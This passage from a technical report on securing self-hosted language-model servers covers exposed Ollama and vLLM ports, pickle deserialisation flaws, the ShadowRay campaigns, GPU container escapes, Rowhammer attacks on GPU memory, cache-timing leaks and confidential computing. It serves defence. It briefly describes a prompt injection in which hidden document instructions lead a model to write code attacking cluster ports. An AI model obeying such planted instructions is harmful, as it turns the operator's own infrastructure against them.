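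Rate limits, which Cohen and Fogel recommend, reduce how much computing time a thief can take. Cisco also suggests changing the port and removing Ollama's name from the server's replies. This may hide the server from simple scans, but anyone who finds it can still use it.

None of this helps an organisation that doesn't know it has an open server. Clark advises organisations to scan their own addresses for port 11434, but this misses servers behind a proxy on another port and machines in employees' homes. In the SentinelLABS study, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32% to 56% of hosts, depending on how the researchers classified them. A cloud provider can shut down a customer's server, but there may be nobody who can shut down a computer on a home connection, or even work out whom to warn.

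## Traffic inside the cluster: vLLM and Ray

An Ollama server is usually one machine with one port to protect. A model split across several machines needs more open ports, because the machines exchange data for every token. Most programs that handle this traffic accept any connection, since their developers assume strangers can't reach the network.

### What the machines exchange

Some of the traffic is control messages. In vLLM and similar engines, CPUs decide which requests run next and where in GPU memory their data goes, while the GPUs do the calculations. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who takes over the CPU side can leak a prompt without copying anything out of the GPU. They used a known flaw in vLLM versions before 0.8.0 to replace the function that looks up each request's part of the KV cache. The new function always returned the first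 request's part. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same time, both received an answer addressed to Alice.

The GPUs also exchange tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass through the model. If each GPU holds a slice of every layer, the GPUs normally combine their partial results twice per layer. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so it needs 160 exchanges per token. Each exchange carries only about 16 KB, but the GPUs have to wait for it to finish.

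Moving a KV cache involves far more data. Some operators process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they have to send the cache between the two groups. With the same model, a 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of 3.3 GB.

Finally, a scheduler starts the engine's processes on each machine and assigns them GPUs. vLLM can do this with Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs on many machines.

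The table, which draws mainly on vLLM's documentation, shows what protects each channel if the operator changes nothing.

| Channel | What it carries | Checks who connects | Encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's web interface | Prompts, answers, some control commands | No (an optional key covers some routes) | No (optional) |
| PyTorch Distributed | Control messages, tensors | No | No |
| KV cache transfer | Caches and messages about them | No | No |
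| vLLM's gRPC interface (off by default) | Prompts, answers, control commands | No | No |
| Ray | Programs to run, and their results | Depends on the version | No (optional) |

PyTorch, the library vLLM is built on, leaves out access checks to save time. A PyTorch component that helps processes find each other listens on all of a machine's addresses by default. vLLM can start this component even on a single server, so an operator without a cluster may still have the open port.

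Configuring a service to use a private address doesn't always stop it from listening on others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a flaw in vLLM's service for transferring KV caches. Operators could give the service a private address, but PyTorch ignored the setting and listened on every address. Anyone who could reach the port could take control of the server by sending it a malicious message.

### Why a pickle message can run code

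To send an object, such as a list of requests, a program first serialises it, which means turning it into a string of bytes. The receiver reverses the process. Some formats, such as JSON, can describe only data like text, numbers and lists. A pickle, Python's own format, is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include an instruction to call a function that the sender has named.

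Developers use pickle because it can rebuild almost any Python object. But a sender can also include a call to a function that runs commands on the receiving machine. Python makes that call while loading the message, before the receiving program can check the contents. Model files saved as pickles pose the same risk.

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, who later published *ShadowMQ* (November 2025), found this pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a messaging library with a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The connection required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server. Meta switched to JSON in October 2024.

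The researchers then found almost the same code in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied some of it from one engine to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security gives no evidence that Meta's or Nvidia's code was copied, so their developers may have made the same mistake independently.

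The repairs differed:

- Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format.
- Nvidia added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. This keeps strangers out, but if the receiver still unpickles messages, anyone who obtains the key can run code.
- SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft hadn't patched Sarathi-Serve, a research project, when the report came out.

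Oligo Security counts vLLM among the repaired engines, but vLLM's maintainers, quoted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, say they decided not to fix the flaw. Both descriptions are fair, because the flaw was in V0, an old version of the engine's core that vLLM had already switched off by default, and its replacement, V1, isn't affected. The maintainers told anyone still using V0 across several machines to secure the network.

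In V0, the secondary machines connected to a primary machine and unpickled what it sent. An attacker had to control or impersonate the primary first, so the flaw is more useful for spreading through a cluster than for getting into one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a related problem in the primary, whose socket accepted connections on every address. The entry's title calls this "data exposure", but its severity score lists no harm to confidentiality and high harm to availability.

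Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It identified them by the greeting ZeroMQ sends. Much other software sends the same greeting, so the count doesn't show how many were AI servers. The company demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but described no real victims.

The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a new case in October in LMCache, a program that stores KV caches outside the GPU so that engines can reuse them. If an operator let LMCache's multiprocess server listen on an address that other machines could reach, anyone who connected could run code without logging in. There was no fix at the time.

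### What vLLM's API key leaves open

vLLM's web interface has an optional API key, a password that programs send with each request. On 9 November 2026 Abdullah Chaudary, an engineer who had led security for an in-house medical AI system, tested which requests need it. As Chaudary (2026) reports in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, version 0.33.0 rejected a chat request without the key at the usual route, /v1/chat/completions. It accepted the same request at /invocations.

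This happens because vLLM requires the key only for routes that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The /invocations route, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, leads to the same model but doesn't require a key.

Chaudary tested without a GPU or a full server. He ran vLLM's unmodified key-checking code in front of stand-in routes that returned a fixed reply, so the test shows only that the check lets the request through. But vLLM's documentation confirms that /invocations gives access to the model without a key. It also lists open routes that pause the engine, cancel other people's requests or update the model's weights. A stranger who finds the port could therefore tamper with the model or disrupt the service, as well as use the model for free.

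In testing, Chaudary found /metrics open and wrote that the documentation lists it as open, but the 24 October version of the documentation doesn't mention it. The rule would still leave the route open, since it is outside the four protected groups. The route reveals the model's name and how busy the server is, but no prompts.

In versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, callers could reach even the protected routes without the key, according to *CVE-2026-48746* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The key check relied on a web address that the server software rebuilt partly from information the caller supplied, so a caller could make a protected route look like an open one.

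The best remedy is a proxy that forwards only the routes users need, as Synacktiv's does for llama.cpp. Chaudary put Nginx in front of the test server and allowed only listed routes, and requests to /invocations and /metrics then failed with a "not found" error. The vLLM project recommends the same approach. The operator also needs to block direct connections to the engine, including its gRPC port if that is on. Anyone who can connect to the gRPC port can generate text or pause the engine, and the proxy's list of web routes doesn't restrict that port.

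### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray is designed to run any code that users submit to the cluster. They can submit it through a job interface, which Ray hosts alongside a web dashboard. Until late 2025, open-source Ray had no login for either, so anyone who could reach the dashboard's port could use the whole cluster. Saglam (2025), who works for Ray's developer, Anyscale, acknowledged the missing login in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*.

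Attackers began to exploit this in late 2023. Oligo Security exposed the campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The attackers used thousands of open servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) described a second campaign by a different group, which called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. The group sent small test jobs to Ray dashboards across the internet and waited for the servers that ran them to contact it. It then used Ray's scheduler to run its software on every machine in a cluster. Compromised clusters searched for new victims, so the attack spread by itself.

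To stay hidden, the group set its software to use about 60% of a cluster's processors and named its mining programs after ordinary system services. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle, so an operator who relied on the dashboard would have missed it. Comments in the attackers' code suggested that a language model had written parts of it.

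GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, but they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. One of the clusters they controlled had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave them access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers could also access database passwords and cloud credentials.

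The researchers give two different counts of Ray servers on the internet, over 200,000 and over 230,000, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. These figures come from Shodan and include decoys set up by researchers. They don't show how many clusters the group took over. The researchers' employer sells protection against such attacks.

vLLM adds another risk when it runs on Ray. By default, it copies nearly all the settings of its main process to every worker machine, and these may include access keys for cloud storage or private models. An intruder on one worker could then read keys that the operator meant to keep on the main machine. vLLM lets operators exclude settings by name, but it treats the whole Ray cluster as equally trusted.

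### Is it a flaw if the makers intended it?

Ray's developers never patched the weakness behind ShadowRay, known as CVE-2023-48022, because they don't consider it a flaw. According to Ray's security documentation, Ray runs the code it receives without distinguishing an experiment from an attack, so operators must isolate the cluster's network and run only trusted code on it. This position has some merit, because a program built to run submitted code has to run it, and a firewall would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns from reaching the dashboards directly.

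Lumelsky and Elbaz answer that many users don't follow this advice, and that disputing the flaw makes matters worse. Because there is no patch, an organisation can keep Ray up to date and still be open to attack. Tools that search code for bugs won't detect the flaw, since the code works as designed.

Anyscale added a login to Ray in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025. When it is on, a cluster rejects requests that don't include its shared secret token. Saglam's announcement said that users would have to opt out, but the released version left the login off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a separate flaw and rates it 9.3 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the programme that assigns CVE numbers rejected the entry, ruling that the default wasn't a vulnerability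 under the vendor's security model and that the entry overlapped with CVE-2023-48022.

Another flaw, disclosed in November 2025, exposed a gap in the makers' argument, because attackers could exploit it even when Ray accepted connections only from the developer's own computer. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page or advertisement could use the developer's browser to send jobs to Ray. Ray was designed to block requests from browsers, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could disguise them. The attackers also had to make the browser treat their site and the local Ray server as the same site.

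Version 2.52.0 fixed this too. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to update. The listing doesn't show how many attacks happened. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that the flaw could help attackers reach Ray servers on nearby machines.

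A token protects against an attack that starts in a browser inside the office, because the malicious page can't read the token. A firewall around the office does little against such an attack. Ray's developers have since moved towards their critics' position. According to Ray's rollout notes, version 2.59 turns tokens on by default for local clusters, but a cluster started by hand without one still runs and only logs a warning. From version 2.61, according to Ray's token documentation, every cluster needs a token unless the operator turns the check off.

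Ray's tokens don't expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so someone who can record the traffic can copy them. Everyone who uses a cluster has the same token and can run any code on the cluster, so teams that don't trust each other need separate clusters.

Platform providers can also enforce the isolation that Ray's developers leave to users. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes how the company's AI platform, OpenShift AI 3.0, runs Ray clusters in a controlled network by default.

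### Closing the cluster's network

The most useful defence is a separate network for the cluster. Each machine has one connection for traffic within the cluster, and only the machines that serve users also have a connection to the office network. PyTorch may listen on both networks, so each machine also needs a firewall that accepts cluster traffic only from the other machines' addresses. vLLM advises blocking all other incoming connections except those to the web interface.

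Users can sometimes get around this isolation through vLLM. If a model accepts images, a user can send a web address and vLLM will fetch the image from it. A malicious user could send an address inside the cluster, and the request would come from a machine that the firewall trusts. Operators can restrict vLLM to a list of approved sites and stop it from following redirects to others.

vLLM's optional demonstration tools carry a similar risk. One of them runs code written by the model in a container that may be able to reach the cluster's network. Instructions hidden in a document could lead the model to write code that attacks PyTorch's open ports. An operator who needs such a tool should give its container no route to the cluster.

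#### Encryption and its cost

Mutual TLS protects the cluster's traffic from an attacker who gets onto the network. Ordinary TLS, which secures most websites, requires only the server to prove its identity with a certificate, but mutual TLS requires both sides to do so, so a machine without a valid certificate can't connect or read the messages. vLLM's internal channels don't support mutual TLS, so the vLLM project suggests adding it with a separate program that runs beside the engine, or using IPsec, which encrypts traffic at the level of network packets. Neither method stops an attacker who controls a machine in the cluster, since that machine has a valid certificate or key.

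Neither vLLM's nor Ray's security documentation gives a measured overhead for encryption. When each layer is split across GPUs, the delay added to each exchange is likely to matter more than the volume of data encrypted. If encryption added 20 microseconds to each of Llama-3-70B's 160 exchanges per token, each token would take 3.2 milliseconds longer, which would slow a model that generates 30 tokens a second by about a tenth. Control messages are smaller and less frequent than tensor transfers, so an operator could encrypt those first and rely on network isolation to protect the tensors.

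Shi and colleagues measured how a different kind of encryption affects throughput. Their system keeps each user's data encrypted with a separate key while vLLM's CPU-side software handles it, and decrypts it just before it goes to the GPU. Throughput fell by at most 5%, or by up to 10.7% when they also used hardware that protects data from the machine's operator and a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. These figures don't include the effect of encrypting traffic between machines.

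#### InfiniBand and management networks

Many GPU clusters use InfiniBand, a fast network whose adapters can copy data directly between the memories of two machines. Because this traffic bypasses the operating system, an ordinary host firewall doesn't filter it. InfiniBand uses partition keys to separate machines instead. Each packet carries the number of a partition, and the receiving adapter drops packets from partitions it doesn't belong to. Machines can also be limited members of a partition, which may exchange data with full members, such as a shared storage server, but not with other limited members.

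A cluster often starts with all its machines in one partition, so the operator has to divide them. A program called the subnet manager assigns partition keys, which, despite their name, aren't secret and don't encrypt anything. Whoever controls the subnet manager can change the partitions, so operators should run it on a machine that users' jobs can't reach.

Servers in data centres usually also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, watch its screen or install a new operating system. An attacker who controls it can do the same and replace every firewall rule described above. The controllers need their own network, which administrators reach through a single well-guarded machine, each using their own login.

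Even a separate management network can be attacked from the servers, because an intruder with administrator rights on a server can often send commands to the controller inside it. If the management network lets controllers contact each other, the intruder may be able to move from one server to the next without using the cluster's network. Blocking connections between controllers closes that path and has little effect on administrators, who connect to each controller from the guarded machine.

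## Sharing a GPU: container escapes and leaks between users

A closed network keeps outsiders away from a cluster, but it doesn't separate the cluster's users from one another. GPUs are expensive, so cloud providers rent one machine to several customers, and companies let several departments share one. Each user then depends on barriers inside the machine to keep the others away from their data.

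### How a container gets its GPU

A container can't use a GPU by default. It needs the device files through which Linux programs reach the GPU, and libraries that match the host's driver. Most operators leave this to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the host's copies of both available inside the container when it starts.

The toolkit does this with hooks, small programs that the container software runs at fixed points in a container's lifecycle. A hook changes things that the container isn't allowed to change, so it runs on the host with administrator rights. Starting even a container with very few privileges therefore involves running a program with nearly full privileges.

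### The 2025 container escape

Researchers at Wiz found a way to take over one of these hooks and reported it to Nvidia in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-23266. The hook inherited environment variables, or settings, from the container's image (the packaged files used to create a container). On Linux, such a setting can make a program load extra code. The hook also started in the container's file system, so a malicious image could supply both the setting and the code, which then ran on the host with full administrator rights.

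The toolkit had treated the image's settings as if the host's administrator had written them. But anyone can write an image, and a container is meant to confine whatever the image holds.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Nvidia's warning that it could lead to data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. On a shared cloud machine, a malicious customer could have stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer there. On a company's own server, an intruder could have copied the weights, read prompts from the engine's memory and deleted firewall rules like those at Bonn. Wiz describes no real attack that used the flaw.

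Even a server that wasn't on the internet was at risk, because the attack arrived inside a container image. An attacker could tamper with an image registry or trick a developer into running a malicious image. Cloud providers that run any image their customers upload were much more exposed than operators that build and check their own.

Nvidia published its advisory on 15 July 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who couldn't update immediately could switch off the vulnerable hook.

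### Later flaws and an intrusion in South Korea

Wiz had already found a similar escape in the toolkit in 2024. Nvidia's first patch for it was incomplete, according to iThome's *容器逃逸* ("Container escape"), a page of Taiwanese security news.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July, describes another flaw, a race condition in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit has checked it but before the toolkit uses it. The attacker might then be able to run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable, so a server last updated in 2025, to version 1.17.8, has this flaw. Red Hat offers no workaround.

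Containers on one machine also share the host's Nvidia driver, which is large and often needs patching. Nvidia's security bulletin of 30 September 2026 covered 114 flaws, according to Security NEXT's Japanese report *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the GPU driver, and Nvidia rated 63 of those as high severity.

On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, announced that attackers had exploited flaws in Nvidia drivers to break into its containers. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that malicious code later turned up on some of the company's hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines and keep them apart. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), NHN hadn't confirmed that personal data left its systems, but it was sending data-leak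 notices to affected customers.

NHN hasn't said which flaws the attackers used, so other operators can't tell whether their updates would have stopped the attack. The case is worrying because Wiz recommends virtual machines as a stronger barrier than containers alone. Nvidia's September bulletin also listed a critical flaw in vGPU, its software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

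A program can sometimes read another user's data without escaping its container. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU's processing cores have small, fast memories for work in progress, and the affected GPUs didn't clear them between programs. An attacker with ordinary access to the GPU could repeatedly read the leftover data and reconstruct the answer another user's chatbot was writing.

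Trail of Bits didn't find the problem on Nvidia's GPUs, and several of the affected manufacturers issued fixes. Deleting a file or closing a program doesn't necessarily erase its data from the GPU's memory, so an operator should make sure the memory is cleared before the next customer uses the GPU.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly. GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, does this every 32 milliseconds. If a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can do this without permission to access the neighbouring rows, which may belong to another user.

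Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In 2025 a University of Toronto team showed with GPUHammer that it also works on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The memory has a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, but the team overwhelmed it by also activating decoy rows.

GPUHammer flipped only about 16 bits per gigabyte, but a single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. If the highest exponent bit flips in a weight of 0.01 stored in a common 16-bit format, the weight becomes about 655, which is large enough that it can dominate the layer's output.

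Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC). The GPU then stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two. ECC uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on the A6000, and slows the card by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on cards of this type.

#### From wrong answers to control of the machine

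GPUBreach, an attack by the same Toronto group, flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what physical memory each program may use. By corrupting an entry in their own page table, the researchers gained access to all of the GPU's memory. They stole secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library and copied a language model's weights. They also cut the accuracy of other models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library.

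They then took over the host. The Nvidia driver runs there with high privileges, and it trusted data from the GPU much as the toolkit's hook had trusted data from the image. The whole attack assumed that ECC was off.

ECC is no longer a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) activated the rows next to their target more often than the decoy rows and got 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off. At that rate, several flips sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. With ECC on, they found 94 errors on an A6000 that the card could detect but not repair. They also found one triple flip that ECC treated as a single flip and "corrected" wrongly, without any warning.

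A detected error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets the card. The team could cause about one error an hour, which they estimate would keep a cloud machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

The errors can also give an attacker control of the host. After an A6000 detects an error it can't repair, its programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for an attacker to use a corrupted page table. This attack worked only when the machine's IOMMU, a component that limits which host memory a device can reach, was off. The undetected triple flip allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

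These attacks can do more than GPUHammer, but so far they haven't affected more kinds of memory. GPUThor worked on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all GDDR6 cards from one generation. It caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that the researchers tested, or on cards with HBM, the memory used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. That doesn't prove these cards are safe, and Nvidia's notice suggests that several generations may be affected.

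The attacker must also be able to run a program on the GPU. A customer who rents part of a GPU can already do this, but an employee who can only type questions into a chat page would first have to find another flaw, such as the ones in vLLM that let strangers run code.

The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers. They also recommend restricting untrusted GPU programs and monitoring the card's count of corrected errors. A sudden rise could reveal an attack, but the counter largely stops working after a few thousand errors, so the alert has to trigger before then.

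ECC is still worth its overhead on these cards. On an A6000 without it, GPUThor took over the machine in about a minute. With ECC on, the attack required about four days of preparation, which gives an administrator time to notice.

### When response times reveal a prompt

An inference engine can leak information between its users even without a hardware flaw or a break-in. The leak comes from prefix caching, which reuses KV cache entries between prompts that open with the same text, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. An attacker can guess the opening of another user's prompt, send it, and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

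Suppose an employee has a copy of a confidential contract and wants to know whether the legal department is working on it. The employee pastes the contract into the chat and measures the delay. A long document takes longer to process from scratch than to fetch from the cache, and the difference may be easy to see.

Recovering text that the attacker doesn't already have is much harder. vLLM reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a guess has to match a whole block. That is nearly impossible for free text, but it could work for a standard form in which only a name is unknown. Reusing one block saves little time, and other users' requests add noise to the measurement. The attacker's own guess also goes into the cache, which spoils a second measurement until the engine discards it.

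Turning off prefix caching stops the leak but can require much more computation. In the Pegatron study of coding agents, Peng and colleagues found that 86.4% of prompt tokens in the self-hosted period came from the cache.

A remedy that uses fewer resources is to let each department reuse only its own cache entries. vLLM supports this with a salt, an optional value in the request that the engine includes when it looks for a match. Requests with different salts never share a cache entry. The gateway should set the salt, because an attacker who could choose it might copy another department's. With separate salts, the engine has to process any opening text that departments share, such as the system prompt, once for each department.

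### GIFT: tracking who owns the data

Salts don't help if an attacker controls the engine, because the attacker can then mix users' data directly. Shi and colleagues did this when they made vLLM answer one user with another user's name. Their defence, GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), records which user owns each piece of data in GPU memory and blocks operations that would mix two users' data.

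With GIFT, the engine no longer controls the GPUs. A small program called the monitor, with 5,600 lines of code, runs in its own virtual machine and is the only program that can use them. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key.
2. The engine schedules the encrypted request and asks the monitor to run each calculation.
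3. The monitor checks who owns the data that the calculation would read. If the data belongs to two users and would end up in one result, it refuses.
4. Otherwise it decrypts the input, runs the calculation and records the owner of the result.
5. Before anything goes back to the engine, the monitor encrypts it with the owner's key.

The monitor would have stopped the attack on Alice and Bob at the third step. It also blocks reads of memory that has no recorded owner, which protects data left there by earlier requests.

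Earlier software that tracked data on GPUs checked every instruction and made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT avoids this because language models repeat a small set of calculations that move data in predictable ways. It has a predefined rule for each calculation, which its monitor applies to whole blocks of data. For example, if a calculation adds the same list of 5,120 numbers to the data of each of 32 requests, checking each instruction would take over 1.1 million tracking operations, while GIFT needs 65. The CPU does the tracking while the GPU is busy with earlier calculations.

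In the researchers' tests, GIFT reduced throughput by up to 5% and used up to 1.24 additional CPU cores and less than 130 MB of memory.

Developers have to help write GIFT's rules, which cover 29 groups of calculations so far. If a calculation's source code is secret, its rule can only be approximate and might miss a leak. GIFT also doesn't check whether answers are correct or try to prevent timing attacks.

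GIFT may also be hard to combine with prefix caching. It adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so the same text looks different every time and the engine can't recognise a repeated opening. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features they turned on in their tests. An operator who had to give up prefix caching could lose far more than 5% of throughput, especially with coding agents, which resend much of the same text with every request.

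### Choosing how to separate users

Operators can separate users with containers, virtual machines and Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides some data-centre GPUs into partitions, each with its own memory and processing cores.

| Choice | What each user gets | What users still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on one GPU | Separate files, processes and network settings | Operating system kernel, driver, GPU | Very little |
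| Virtual machines | A separate kernel as well | Hypervisor, and the GPU if several machines use it | Some speed, more administration |
| MIG partitions | Part of the GPU's memory and cores | Host kernel and driver, unless combined with virtual machines | Large models may not fit in a partition |
| One customer per GPU | A whole GPU | Host kernel and driver, unless combined with virtual machines | Idle GPUs |

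Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents one customer from flipping bits in another's GPU memory. But the GPUBreach attack went from the GPU to the host, so customers with separate GPUs may still be able to attack each other if they share a machine. Virtual machines add a barrier, and giving each customer a separate machine removes the problem. The GPUBreach paper lists the risk for MIG as unknown. Operators use MIG mainly on server GPUs with HBM, and the GPUBreach team knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on those GPUs.

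Peng and colleagues estimate that one developer would pay $10,752 to reserve four GPUs around the clock for 28 days. A developer who shared them and paid for 160 hours would owe $2,560.

Pegatron's departments share a cluster. The company uses MIG to separate smaller workloads, but not on the GPUs that run the large model, because each layer of that model is split across four GPUs. Each department has its own area of the cluster, and network rules limit traffic between these areas. Mutual TLS encrypts the connections, and each developer has a token that determines what they may use.

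Peng and colleagues argue that these layers isolate departments from each other even though the engine may reuse cache entries across requests, but they don't report testing this. A token controls who may send a request, and encryption hides the request on the network, but neither changes how quickly the engine replies. Two developers in different departments could still learn something about each other's prompts from the timing. Giving each department its own cache salt would prevent this with little overhead. Separate engines would also protect the departments from a hijacked engine, but each extra copy of GLM-5.2 would need another four GPUs.

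## Encrypted GPU computing and the TEE.fail attack

Containers and virtual machines separate users from each other but don't protect them from the host. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it, which is why the malicious code on NHN Cloud's hypervisors was so serious. Disk encryption protects weights from someone who steals a drive or a backup, but not from an administrator of the running host. GPUs can't run a large model at a useful speed while its weights are encrypted, so the engine has to decrypt them first. The administrator can then copy the weights from memory, or copy the key.

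### Where to keep the key

Operators who encrypt stored weights usually use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A random data key encrypts the weight files, and a master key encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can be stored with the files because it is useless without the master key.

The master key never leaves the key-management service, which is a separate system. When the engine starts, it sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the requester's identity, decrypts the data key and returns it. To replace the master key, the operator re-encrypts only the data key, not hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The service can log every request. If the operator destroys the master key, every copy of the encrypted files becomes unreadable to anyone who doesn't already have the data key.

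The weak point is how the service checks a server's identity before releasing the data key. It normally relies on a password or certificate stored on the server, so an intruder who controls the host can use that credential to request the key. Confidential computing makes the check stricter by requiring the server to prove what hardware it has and what software it is running.

### Starting a confidential GPU server

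The proof comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the machine's own operator isn't meant to be able to read. A deployment with one GPU starts like this:

1. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. It encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. It also records a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software loaded at the start.
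2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and checks its own firmware. It then opens an encrypted session with the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation report, a signed statement of their measurements. The signatures lead back to the manufacturers, so software on the host can't forge them.
4. The virtual machine sends both reports to a key server. The server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those that the weights' owner has approved. It also checks that the reports are new, typically by looking for a random number that it has just sent.
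5. If everything matches, the server releases the data key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weight files in its protected memory. It encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival.

Nvidia describes the GPU's part in this, and *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, combines the two reports. *C8s* calls the CPU the trust anchor because the GPU produces its own attestation report, but software inside the CPU's TEE has to confirm that the report comes from the GPU it is using. According to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), Nvidia published a design in March 2026 that releases model keys in this way. The design also runs each group of containers in its own virtual machine, which removes the shared kernel that Synacktiv had accepted as a risk.

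Accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. *C8s* describes that memory as encrypted. *CloakLM*, drawing on a detailed security study of Nvidia's system, reports that confidential mode controls who may read the memory but leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. If *CloakLM* is right, someone who could probe the chip might still read them.

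### Who can still get at the weights

An owner who uses this system no longer has to trust the host's administrators or its hypervisor to keep the weights secret, although either can still switch the machine off. The owner must still trust Intel or AMD, and Nvidia, to build their chips and firmware correctly and protect their signing keys, which is hard to verify from outside. Nvidia's system is proprietary and highly complex, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and they reported security findings to the company.

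The software inside the virtual machine matters just as much. Attestation proves that the approved version of vLLM is running, but that version may have a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the protected area, where the weights are. Shi and colleagues reduce this risk with a version of GIFT for confidential computing, which puts only their small monitor and the GPU inside the protected area and leaves the engine outside. This lowers throughput by up to 7% in ordinary use.

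Whoever decides which measurements the key server accepts can also obtain the weights by approving a program that copies them. An owner could require two people to approve each change to the accepted measurements.

Some attacks exploit what the measurements leave out. The host gives each virtual machine a set of ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs that the machine's operating system runs. BadAML, an attack published in 2025, used these tables to read and change protected memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but that Google's cloud publishes no signed values to compare them with. A customer there can't easily tell whether the tables are safe.

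Customers who rent GPUs also need a provider that offers confidential machines. Zhou and colleagues found no hardware or cryptographic method that customers could use to protect themselves from a provider without that provider's cooperation.

### The effect on speed

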